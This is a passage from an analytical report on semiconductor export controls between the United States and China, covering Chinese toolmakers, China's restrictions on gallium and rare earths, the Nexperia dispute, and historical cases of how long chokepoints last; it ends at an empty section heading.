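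Allen attributes much of the change to companies legally avoiding controls, since the early rules often covered only goods shipped from the United States. The chief executive of KLA told investors in 2020 that a new rule would affect the tools it made in California, but KLA also has factories in Israel and Singapore. A control that covers only shipments from the United States can therefore reduce American manufacturing jobs without keeping many machines out of China.

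Stockpiling ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls explains another part of the increase, and the data end before the December 2024 controls. The 66% increase is therefore good evidence that a control by one country alone leaks, but weak evidence of what happens once its allies join.

Losing sales to China may also matter less to toolmakers than it seems. Allen argues that the controls changed where companies buy advanced tools more than how many they buy. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in 2024 that the company plans around worldwide demand for wafers, not demand from any one country. If a Chinese plant cannot make a chip, a plant in Taiwan or Arizona will probably buy the machine to make it.

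According to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40% in the restricted fields relative to other fields. Chinese technology companies also filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less there. Companies file foreign patents mainly to protect sales in a market, so these declines may reflect weaker commercial interest more than less innovation.

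### Chinese firms on the Entity List

Chinese companies became much smaller after being added to the Entity List. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares them with other Chinese firms, using company accounts from 2012 to 2024. After a listing, revenue fell by 58%, assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The firms' solvency did not change significantly, so the listings did not generally put them out of business.

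The 58% may be too high, because Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, could not see whether firms had moved business to new affiliates. Some do, like the Chinese defence university that bought Cadence's software under an alias for five years. Sales through an unlisted affiliate would look like lost sales in the MITRE data.

Chinese firms on the Entity List also seem to have done more research. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, examined companies on China's domestic stock markets from 2017 to 2022 and found that a listing significantly raised patent applications and research spending. Several other studies found similar effects, but at least one, which used an international patent database, found that firms on the list filed fewer patents and that other inventors cited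 them less.

All of these studies have trouble finding a fair comparison group. American officials choose which companies to restrict based on their technological importance, and such companies might have patented more even without the controls. The studies' samples also differ, which matters because large listed firms can raise money for research more easily than small private ones.

A 2007 rule provides a better comparison. The US government had planned to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses, but dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

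The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their total imports of those goods fell by 55.4%, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the loss. The firms' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, while their sales fell by 3.4%. They also patented more in unrelated fields, which suggests a general effort to adapt and not just a search for substitutes.

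Domestic suppliers of the restricted goods increased their related patents by 361%, but from a very low base. The number rose from about 0.02 patents a year per supplier to about 0.09, or roughly 90 extra patents a year across the 1,321 affected suppliers.

The supplier result also has a flaw. Records of who sold to whom began in 2014, so Liu and colleagues assumed that the same relationships had existed since 2000. A company that invented a substitute after 2007 and was selling it by 2014 would count as a supplier from 2000, which would exaggerate the response.

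The results for the importers are more robust, especially the increase in patents. That increase remained when the economists matched firms more closely on size, growth and past research, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The dropped goods also differed from the restricted ones, because officials had considered each good's military value and whether other countries sold it when deciding what to restrict.

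The 2007 rule is good evidence that controls can stimulate research in the target country. It is weaker evidence that controls on EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory would do the same, because these are much harder to copy than most of the goods the rule covered.

### Chinese toolmakers

Sales of Chinese chipmaking tools are more direct evidence than patents of whether substitutes work well enough to sell. Allen calculates that Chinese suppliers provided 9.6% of the equipment that plants in China bought in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein put their share at 15%. The Chinese research firm Jiwei put the 2025 share at about 23%, as 이 (2026) reports in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*.

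Chinese tools have a higher share when measured by number instead of value. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) puts it at about 35% for 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. If this figure and the 23% share by value cover the same machines, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. That is plausible, since scanners are among the most expensive tools and nearly all of them are foreign.

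The memory maker YMTC wants to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*).

Chinese toolmakers are still small outside their own country. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for CSET, estimate their shares of the world market in 2025:

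| Type of tool | Chinese share of world sales |
|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

These are Chinese firms' strongest categories apart from lithography, so their share of the whole market must be below 10%, which is less than House Science Committee Democrats estimated for 2024. Chinese firms gained most in deposition tools and in ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. They lost ground in tools for assembling, testing and packaging chips.

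Growth has not made the toolmakers very profitable. Nine of the ten publicly traded toolmakers increased their revenue by 14 to 49% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not rise, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*. The two largest increases in profit came mainly from items unrelated to equipment sales.

### Controls or subsidies?

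China's government wanted domestic chipmaking tools long before the controls. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese firms to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020, make immersion scanners by 2025 and make EUV machines by 2030. The state's main chip investment fund bought a stake in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and AMEC's rival Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

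Allen found that research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He also notes that China came to dominate solar cells and the machines for making them without any American export controls. The 2022 rules may even have held Chinese toolmakers back by stopping American firms from selling them parts and expert help.

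The old roadmap gives a rough idea of what China expected to achieve without the controls. In September 2024 Bernstein judged that China would probably beat the roadmap's targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. SMIC was only testing a domestic immersion scanner in 2025, the roadmap's target year for Chinese firms to produce such scanners. Government targets are often optimistic, but Chinese toolmakers would probably have come closer to the equipment targets if the controls had sharply accelerated their progress.

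The controls had a clearer effect on the toolmakers' customers. A chipmaker that can buy the best foreign tools has little reason to help a local supplier fix an unreliable one. That changed after April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, although no significant American control applied to it yet. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the project.

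YMTC's response also shows a limit of difference-in-differences. If unlisted Chinese chipmakers also prepare for a cut-off, comparing listed and unlisted firms misses that part of the effect. The studies of the Entity List could therefore understate how much American policy has encouraged Chinese substitutes.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have inadvertently strengthened China's localization push, alongside public investment and government orders to buy local products. That is hard to reconcile with Allen's emphasis on earlier policy, but each account fits part of the evidence. The subsidies largely created the toolmakers, and the controls helped them find buyers.

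Some of the recent rise in the Chinese share has other causes. Stockpiling of foreign tools held it down in 2023 and 2024, so it would have risen once the stockpiling ended even if local firms had sold no more than before. A worldwide equipment shortage has also sent buyers to Chinese suppliers. The toolmakers' revenue growth shows that the increase is partly real, but nobody has used a proper comparison group to separate these causes.

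### Open AI models

Earlier policy also complicates explanations for the rise of China's open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, run and adapt. Jin and colleagues link that rise to American containment, reasoning that a developer who might lose access to American chips or models will prefer a model that can run on whatever hardware is available and that nobody can withdraw.

To test this, they counted how often developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, copied, or "forked", projects into their own accounts in the five weeks before and after four American policy events. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks.

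The timing fits their argument, but the design cannot show that the controls caused the increase:

- They assigned countries by the hour of the day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese and the rest as American. GitHub records time in UTC, so the "Chinese" group would include the European working day and the American morning.
- One of the four events, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, was mainly a subsidy for American factories and not an export control.
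- They measured changes from the week before each event. For the October 2022 controls, that week fell mostly in China's National Day holiday, when fewer people write code.
- The weeks after the December 2024 controls included the release of DeepSeek-V3, which gave developers a reason of their own to copy code.

They partly guard against such problems by also tracking projects unrelated to language models. This comparison removes the holiday effect only if the holiday reduced forks by the same number in both groups, which is unlikely if language-model projects normally get more forks.

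Their evidence that Chinese research shifted towards saving computing power is no stronger. They compared the number of Chinese and American papers on the subject, not the share of each country's output. China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly, so the gap would have widened even if Chinese researchers had not changed their priorities.

Chinese companies may also have reasons unrelated to export controls for releasing open models. Beijing's 2021 five-year plan already encouraged open-source communities. A newcomer can also win users by giving its model away, and Meta published the weights of its Llama models without facing export controls.

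Jin and colleagues have better evidence that Chinese open models have spread. American and Chinese researchers mention them in papers at broadly similar rates, and researchers at American companies use them too. American patents almost never mention them, perhaps because company lawyers prefer not to disclose the use of a Chinese model.

They describe the policy events as "associated with" the growth of China's open models, and their evidence supports only an association. A stronger test would compare Chinese labs that lost access to Nvidia's chips with labs that kept it through data centers abroad, and check whether the first group then released more of its models.

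## What leverage does China hold in return?

China's strongest levers are metals that Western countries stopped producing because Chinese plants sold them for less. Beijing has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths since 2023, and Washington has withdrawn or suspended several of its own controls to restore supply. Chinese licensing rules that applied to every country did much more damage than a ban aimed at the United States alone, which did little.

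### How China came to make 99% of the world's gallium

Gallium is not mined on its own. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains an average of about 50 grams of it per tonne, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary. Refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda to extract alumina, the raw material for aluminium metal. Some of the gallium dissolves too and builds up in the liquid as the plant reuses it. A refinery with the right equipment can recover this gallium, but most refineries outside China don't.

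American companies use about 19,000 kilograms of gallium a year, which is roughly what 380,000 tonnes of bauxite contain. A large refinery processes several million tonnes of bauxite a year, so one plant could supply the whole United States even if it recovered only a fraction of the gallium.

China's capacity to make primary gallium grew from 140,000 kilograms a year in 2010 to about 600,000 in 2016, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2021). A worldwide surplus began in 2012, and Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016. The United States had stopped in 1987. In 2025 China made about 900,000 kilograms and had the capacity for 1.6 million. Its spare capacity is about 37 times what American companies use, so anyone who builds a rival plant risks China flooding the market.

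Gallium matters less to AI chips than its place in the concentration rankings suggests, because the processors and memory in an accelerator are made of silicon. Gallium compounds are used in lasers, including some in optical transceivers, and in chips for power supplies, radio and radar.

### Reserves, mines and refineries

Akimitsu asks whether China's hold on minerals comes from geology or from investment, and compares its share at each stage:

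| Mineral | China's share of reserves | Of mining | Of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 1.3% | Under 3% | 79% |
| Copper | Under 9% | Under 12% | 48% |
| Graphite | 32% | 78% | 93% |
| Rare earths | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| Tungsten | 53% | 79% | Not measured |
| Gallium | No separate reserves | Not mined | 99% |

China's share is larger at the refinery than in the ground in every case where Akimitsu has figures, and he concludes that the concentration is "built rather than geological". Johnston (2026) reports in *Rare Earths* that Brazil has a quarter of the world's rare-earth reserves but mined only about 2,000 of the 390,000 tonnes produced worldwide in 2025.

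The conclusion is most convincing for gallium, cobalt refining and graphite. It is weaker for rare earths, a group of 17 metals used mainly in strong magnets. China has half of the total reserves, but the distribution differs between metals. Most of the scarcer "heavy" ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, come from clay deposits in southern China and neighbouring Myanmar. A country that builds its own refinery would still need a supply of suitable ore.

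### China's export rules

China's Ministry of Commerce announced in July 2023 that exporters of gallium and germanium, a metal used in fibre optics and infrared lenses, would need licences. On 3 December 2024, the day after the American control on high-bandwidth memory took effect, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. It imposed export controls on rare earths in April 2025, during a tariff war, and expanded them in October. China also banned exports of rare-earth processing technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. That ban makes it harder for other countries to build refineries.

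| Measure | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

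The October 2025 rules were China's version of the foreign direct product rule. They covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. A Japanese magnet would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. The ministry also planned to decide case by case on exports used to make advanced logic and memory chips.

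After President Trump and President Xi reached a deal in autumn 2025, China suspended the October rules and the gallium ban for a year. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions by only two months while it negotiated a broader trade deal with Washington. The ban on sales to American military users never lapsed. According to Johnston, China has also eased the burden of the April 2025 licences by giving general licences to selected exporters.

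### What the gallium ban did

Prices rose sharply after 2023, but American companies went on using about as much gallium as before. The table combines Schnebele's figures with those of Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gallium consumption (kg) | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| US imports of gallium metal (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
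| Average price of those imports ($ per kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Germanium metal price in Europe ($ per kg) | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

Germanium became much scarcer than gallium. China exported 36,656 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 and only 7,520 in the same months of 2025. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, although imports of germanium dioxide rose and made up for some of the decline.

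*Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) concludes that the controls raised costs but gave China no lasting leverage. It says American buyers found other suppliers, mainly in Canada, Japan and Germany. But Canada and Germany made no primary gallium, and Japan made only about 3,000 kilograms. Apart from scrap and old stocks, most of the gallium those countries sold must have originally come from China.

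China's ban on gallium exports failed mainly because it covered only the United States. Producers outside China make about 9,000 kilograms of primary gallium a year, less than half of what American companies use, so a ban on every buyer would be much harder to evade.

The United States could easily prepare for a gallium cutoff by stockpiling the metal, which keeps for years. At the 2025 import price, a year's supply for the whole country costs about $11 million. But American users held only about two months' supply at the end of 2025, hardly more than before China's export ban.

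Kumar and Kotasthane also expect China's metals to be a weaker lever than lithography, because other countries know how to make gallium and stopped only when buying it was cheaper, whereas only the current supplier knows how to make an EUV machine. Know-how is a good guide to who can eventually replace a supplier, but a buyer may run out of metal long before a new plant opens.

Rare-earth magnets show how quickly this can happen. China's April 2025 licensing requirements applied to exports to all countries, so buyers could not easily avoid them. That May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped a Chicago car plant for a week because it ran out of magnets.

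### Nexperia

China has also gained leverage from a factory in Dongguan, in southern China, that packages some of the world's cheapest chips. It belongs to Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple transistors and diodes, many of them for cars. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, and the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024.

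In September 2025 the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, citing poor governance and risks to Europe's supply. A Dutch court then suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder as a director and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent control. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers ran short of parts within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. China began allowing shipments again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order the same month.

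The court's measures stayed in place, and the company has effectively split in two. The Chinese side found its own supply of wafers, while the Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The two sides have sued each other. A Chinese court froze 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets in August 2026, as Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports, and Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others. On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering or face fines of up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

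Although a government can suspend an export rule in a day, the Dutch government could not suspend a court ruling or undo the distrust between the company's two halves.

### The draft rule on memory bonding

China is also starting to control exports of know-how in which its companies lead. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 more technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them related to AI. The restricted technologies include the design of 3D flash memory and of AI chips that join several pieces of silicon, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The government says the list targets no particular country.

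*China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes what seems to be part of the same draft, under which companies would need Beijing's approval to export the technology for bonding wafers of flash memory. YMTC, China's main flash maker, builds the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two face to face. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly arranged to license YMTC's patents. The draft also covers DRAM, but not finished chips or drives.

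If Beijing refused, the Korean companies would have to design around the patents or risk lawsuits. That could delay their products, but it would not stop production, because both companies have their own bonding research. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, and patents are public documents, so the final text will have to specify whether licensing one counts as an export.

### Measures traded for measures

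Beijing and Washington have repeatedly exchanged one restriction for another since 2024:

| Western measure | Chinese measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Control on high-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | Gallium and germanium ban, December 2024 | China suspended the ban, and the memory control stayed |
| Letters restricting design software, May 2025 | Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | Washington withdrew the letters in July, and China eased the flow of licences |
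| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | Both sides suspended their rules for a year |
| Dutch order on Nexperia, September 2025 | Block on Nexperia's exports from China, October 2025 | Both sides relented in November |

The affiliates rule extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed one. It would have closed the loophole that lets listed Chinese firms move business to subsidiaries, so giving up the rule slightly weakened every other listing. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the July 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to the talks over rare-earth magnets.

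Chinese retaliation has so far reversed new Western measures much more often than old ones. Washington kept the 2022 chip rules and the control on HBM, and EUV machines remained restricted. China likewise kept its 2023 and April 2025 licence requirements. New rules are easier to withdraw because companies and allies have not yet adapted to them. Retaliation may also stop some controls before anyone announces them, which a count of traded measures would miss.

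The next test of China's leverage could come in January. If Congress passes the MATCH Act with the defence bill, Beijing can respond by letting its suspensions expire a few weeks later. The act would be harder to bargain away than a BIS letter, because the president could not simply withdraw a law.

### Building supply outside China

Western governments are now paying companies to produce what China restricts. Gallium production should be the quickest to expand, because Western countries already refine about a third of the world's alumina. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the world's bauxite and zinc plants could recover five times as much gallium as they do now.

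- In Australia, a project with American and Japanese backing plans to recover up to 100,000 kilograms a year at Alcoa's Wagerup refinery.
- The Greek company Metlen plans 50,000 kilograms a year by 2028, as part of an investment of about €295 million that also covers bauxite and alumina.
- The US government awarded $29.9 million in November 2025 for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste.

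The Australian and Greek plants together would make about eight times what American companies use. They also have to stay in business if China cuts its price, which is what drove out the earlier producers.

The United States has tried to solve that problem for rare earths with a guaranteed price. In July 2025 the Defense Department promised MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide for ten years. The market price averaged $69 in 2025, so the guarantee would have cost taxpayers $41 a kilogram. The company plans to open a large magnet plant in 2028.

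American production of rare-earth compounds and metals grew from 800 tonnes in 2023 to 8,900 tonnes in 2025, about a third of what the country uses. Production of heavy rare earths will probably take longer to expand.

### Countries with one lever

The Netherlands and South Korea each control something that both superpowers need, but neither has much else to bargain with. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, advises such countries to keep their leverage in reserve within alliances, as a deterrent, rather than use it routinely.

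The Dutch government already refuses to let ASML sell EUV machines to China, so it can now threaten to withhold only older scanners and, above all, their servicing. The MATCH Act could move that decision to the US government, leaving the Dutch with less to bargain with in their next dispute with China. During the Nexperia dispute, the Dutch government did not publicly threaten to withhold either the scanners or the servicing, perhaps because China is such a large customer of ASML.

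South Korea has a similar problem. American rules already stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling HBM to Chinese companies, and their large plants in China are an easy target for Beijing. South Korea now has more leverage over Nvidia than over Huawei, because Nvidia still depends on Korean memory. Seoul could hardly cut off its ally's most valuable company, but it can bring up that dependence when it negotiates the yearly American approvals for tools at the Korean plants in China.

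## How long do chokepoints last?

Past chokepoints have lasted from about a year to several decades after a government began using them. Using a chokepoint usually makes it end sooner, because the target has a reason to pay for a substitute and local suppliers gain customers they could not win before. But a good supplier keeps improving its product, so the target may replace the version it lost and still need the newest one.

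### A guaranteed market for substitutes

A local supplier that competes with a better foreign product has few customers, so it earns too little to improve and never learns how its product fails in daily use. Chinese companies created many of their country's dependencies this way, by choosing trusted foreign suppliers over untested domestic ones, according to Chinese state newspaper articles described in CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*.

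A foreign export ban solves this problem for the local supplier, because customers have to buy its product and help to fix it, as YMTC began to do in 2019. The ban works like an import ban, which the target's own government could hardly have imposed without protests from its companies. Companies that can still buy abroad also start looking for alternatives, in case they lose access too.

Critics warned that export controls could backfire even before the October 2022 chip rules. That September, Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher argued in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) that the United States should push technology forward instead of banning sales of older tools. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) warns that controls give China an incentive to develop its own technology. Tech Policy Press'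 *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* calls Huawei the main beneficiary and points to software as well. Chinese developers used to write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and those who have rewritten them for Huawei's chips have less reason to return to Nvidia if Washington lifts its controls.

Some of the evidence for the argument is weak. Bresnick and Sher cited a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, but SMIC had made it with foreign machines, so it was not evidence that China had replaced them. It showed that those machines could do more than officials had assumed. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82% of American companies with delayed export licences thought a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. These companies want faster licences, so they may overstate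 the competition, and the foreign supplier's product may be worse.

### Catching up with a supplier that keeps improving

Defenders of export controls reply that the target has to catch up with a moving frontier. Suppose the target is *G* years behind and covers *r* years of the supplier's progress in each calendar year. Then

years to catch up = *G* / (*r* − 1)

A target ten years behind its supplier never catches up if it advances at the same speed (*r* = 1). It catches up in 40 years if it advances 25% faster, 20 years if 50% faster and ten years if twice as fast. Followers often move faster because they know which approach works and can hire people who have done it before. Chinese memory makers seem to be gaining on Korean ones, but they are starting on HBM3E just as the Korean makers move to HBM4.

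The frontier moves faster for some technologies than for others. Immersion scanners have had the same numerical aperture since 2007, so a Chinese toolmaker that wants to match their resolution has a fixed target, although ASML is still improving their speed and overlay. EUV machines are still improving in resolution as well as in speed and overlay.

The target may also manage without the newest product. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* recalls that American officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind" but argues that older chips can replace newer ones. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) notes that Chinese firms then need more chips, more power and larger data centers to reach the same performance. Chinese AI projects therefore become more expensive every year as the frontier advances, but they remain possible.

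Beaumier and Cartwright note that a cut-off can entrench the network position of the government that imposes it, because it forces companies to reroute their business. When TSMC gave up Huawei's orders to keep using American tools, for example, it became more dependent on customers that Washington approves of.

### Use it now or save it?

The Tony Blair Institute's advice to keep leverage in reserve makes sense only if an unused chokepoint lasts much longer than a used one. As an invented example, suppose the target has a 5% chance each year of replacing an unused chokepoint, and a 15% chance once somebody has used it. A chokepoint's average life is 1 divided by the yearly chance, so it is 20 years if unused and 6.7 years if used.

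Now suppose that a government expects a crisis in ten years, such as a war, in which the chokepoint would be especially valuable. If the government saves the chokepoint until then, the chance that it still exists is 0.95^10, or 60%. If the government uses it from the start, the chance is 0.85^10, or 20%, but the government gets an average of 5.4 years of ordinary use in the meantime. Saving the chokepoint adds 40 percentage points to the chance of having it in the crisis. That is worth giving up 5.4 years of ordinary use only if using it in the crisis is worth more than 5.4 / 0.40, or about 13, years of ordinary use.

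| Years until the crisis | Chance it still exists if the government saves it | Chance if the government uses it now | Average years of ordinary use before the crisis | Saving pays if the crisis is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 44% | 3.7 | 11 ordinary years |
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 5.4 | 13 ordinary years |
| 20 | 36% | 4% | 6.4 | 20 ordinary years |

Using a chokepoint early is therefore worthwhile for a government that gains something substantial from it every year, even though use erodes the chokepoint. A government that would gain little in ordinary years should wait. The example leaves out deterrence, which favours waiting because a chokepoint held in reserve may prevent the crisis.

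The result depends heavily on how fast the target would replace the chokepoint anyway. China planned for self-sufficiency long before the controls. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, concluded in *U.S. Supply Chain* (2022) that American actions had led Beijing to "hasten longstanding plans". If those plans alone gave a 12% yearly chance of replacement, rather than 5%, saving the chokepoint for a crisis in ten years would make sense only if the crisis were worth about 66 ordinary years. Defenders of the controls can therefore accept that a cut-off speeds up the target's efforts, as long as they show that those efforts were already large.

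### Four earlier cut-offs

The rates in the example are guesses, but earlier cut-offs give some idea of how long replacement takes. The oldest two date from the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, mainly through a committee called CoCom that operated from 1950 to 1994.

| What the target or its suppliers lost | Substitute | Time to replace | Quality |
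|---|---|---|---|
| Wide steel pipe for the Soviet Union, 1962 | Pipe from Soviet mills | About a year | Good enough for an oil pipeline |
| IBM's System/360 computers | A Soviet-bloc copy, the ES series | About seven years after IBM's first deliveries | Less reliable, and IBM had already moved on to System/370 |
| American satellites and parts for China, 1999 | European satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts | Eight years | Good, but some contained American parts |
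| The same | China's own DFH-4 satellite | Seven years | The first two failed in orbit |
| Japanese hydrogen fluoride for South Korea, 2019 | South Korean acid | Under a year | Comparable purity |
| Japanese EUV photoresist for South Korea, 2019 | South Korean photoresist, and imports from Belgium | Two years or more | Only a partial replacement |

NATO members stopped selling wide pipe to the Soviet Union at Washington's urging, though Britain refused to take part. The Soviet Union still finished its oil pipeline to Eastern Europe, at most about a year late. But after West Germany lifted its embargo in 1966, the Soviet Union went back to buying foreign pipe, and in 1970 ordered 1.2 million tonnes from the German company Mannesmann for gas pipelines. So a country that has developed its own substitute may still prefer the foreign product.

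Soviet-bloc computers fit the moving-frontier argument better. The bloc copied IBM's design partly to run Western software, and it stayed behind IBM until the Soviet Union collapsed. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, conclude that CoCom did not keep key technologies out of Soviet hands. The bloc could have obtained these technologies and still lagged, because acquiring a few advanced machines through spies and middlemen is much easier than mass-producing them.

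Lind and Mastanduno also conclude from CoCom that the list of controlled goods tends to grow, which weakens enforcement and encourages allies to defect. Triolo writes in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that American controls on China have followed a similar course. Officials meant to protect a few critical technologies, but the controls ended up covering large parts of the chip industry.

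Enforcement of export controls failed badly in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. CEPA's *H200* argues that tighter American controls on machine tools then drove American toolmakers out of business. That overstates the effect of the controls, since Japanese competitors had already taken a large part of the American market before the sale became public in 1987.

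The satellite controls are a clearer case of damage to the supplier. Congress put commercial satellites under the same rules as weapons after American companies had helped China investigate its rocket failures. The rules also covered small American parts in foreign satellites, which gave European makers a reason to stop using those parts. By one widely quoted estimate, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008, though European makers might have gained some of that share without the controls.

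The satellite case shows both sides of the erosion argument. Thales Alenia Space, the French-Italian company that sold the satellites, later found that American suppliers had wrongly told it some parts were uncontrolled, and it dropped the product line. Removing American parts completely was harder than the company's advertising suggested. But the loss of business worried Congress enough that it voted at the end of 2012 to loosen the rules, though not for China. CNAS (2020) warns more generally that export controls can do lasting damage to American industries if officials ignore how technology has spread abroad.

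In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020, but its chip plants never had to stop. Japan still supplied about three-quarters of South Korea's EUV photoresist in 2022, down from more than 90%. A Belgian plant partly owned by a Japanese company supplied part of the difference.

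South Korea could quickly replace Japan's high-purity hydrogen fluoride but not its EUV photoresist. Japan dominated the supply of both, so market share doesn't explain the difference. Korean companies already made less pure hydrogen fluoride and mainly had to purify it further, whereas photoresist makers spend years adjusting their recipes together with the chipmaker that will use them. By the time Japan lifted its export controls in March 2023, Japanese companies had lost much of their hydrogen fluoride business.

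China probably replaces technology faster than the Soviet Union did. CSIS points out that China trades extensively with the West and has a far healthier economy, so it can buy more parts, hire more engineers and sell its substitutes abroad. But EUV machines have far more parts and specialised suppliers than any product in the table.

### China's list of 35 dependencies

The best-known inventory of China's foreign dependencies comes from *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese science ministry. According to CSET's *Revealed*, the newspaper published 35 articles between April and July 2018, each about one technology that China had to import. The technologies include lithography machines, photoresists, design software, aircraft-engine parts, the main bearings of tunnel-boring machines, laser sensors for cars and separator films for lithium batteries.

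Chinese officials had long complained that others controlled key technologies, but they rarely said which ones. CSET considers the articles a notable exception. The newsletter The Asymmetric traces the list to American actions against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, after which Beijing set up a national technology security system and its main science funder started an emergency project on chokepoints. The ZTE ban came in the month the series began, but the Huawei listing came ten months after the series ended, so it cannot have caused the list.

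Nobody has audited how many of the 35 technologies China has replaced. DiskMFR, a flash-memory vendor, counted at least 21 in its post *China's 35 Critical Technologies*, about five years after the articles appeared. It relied on public information and did not apply one test to all 35, so a laboratory prototype could count the same as a product that customers choose. Zhang writes in *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* that export controls and sanctions have forced China to speed up its efforts.

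Some of China's clearest successes on the list owe little to export controls. Chinese companies now lead the world in battery separators and in laser sensors for cars because China's electric-car industry gave them an enormous market. No foreign government had cut off either product. China still depends heavily on advanced scanners and design software from abroad, even though the United States and its allies have restricted them for years.

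### What the September 2026 headlines counted

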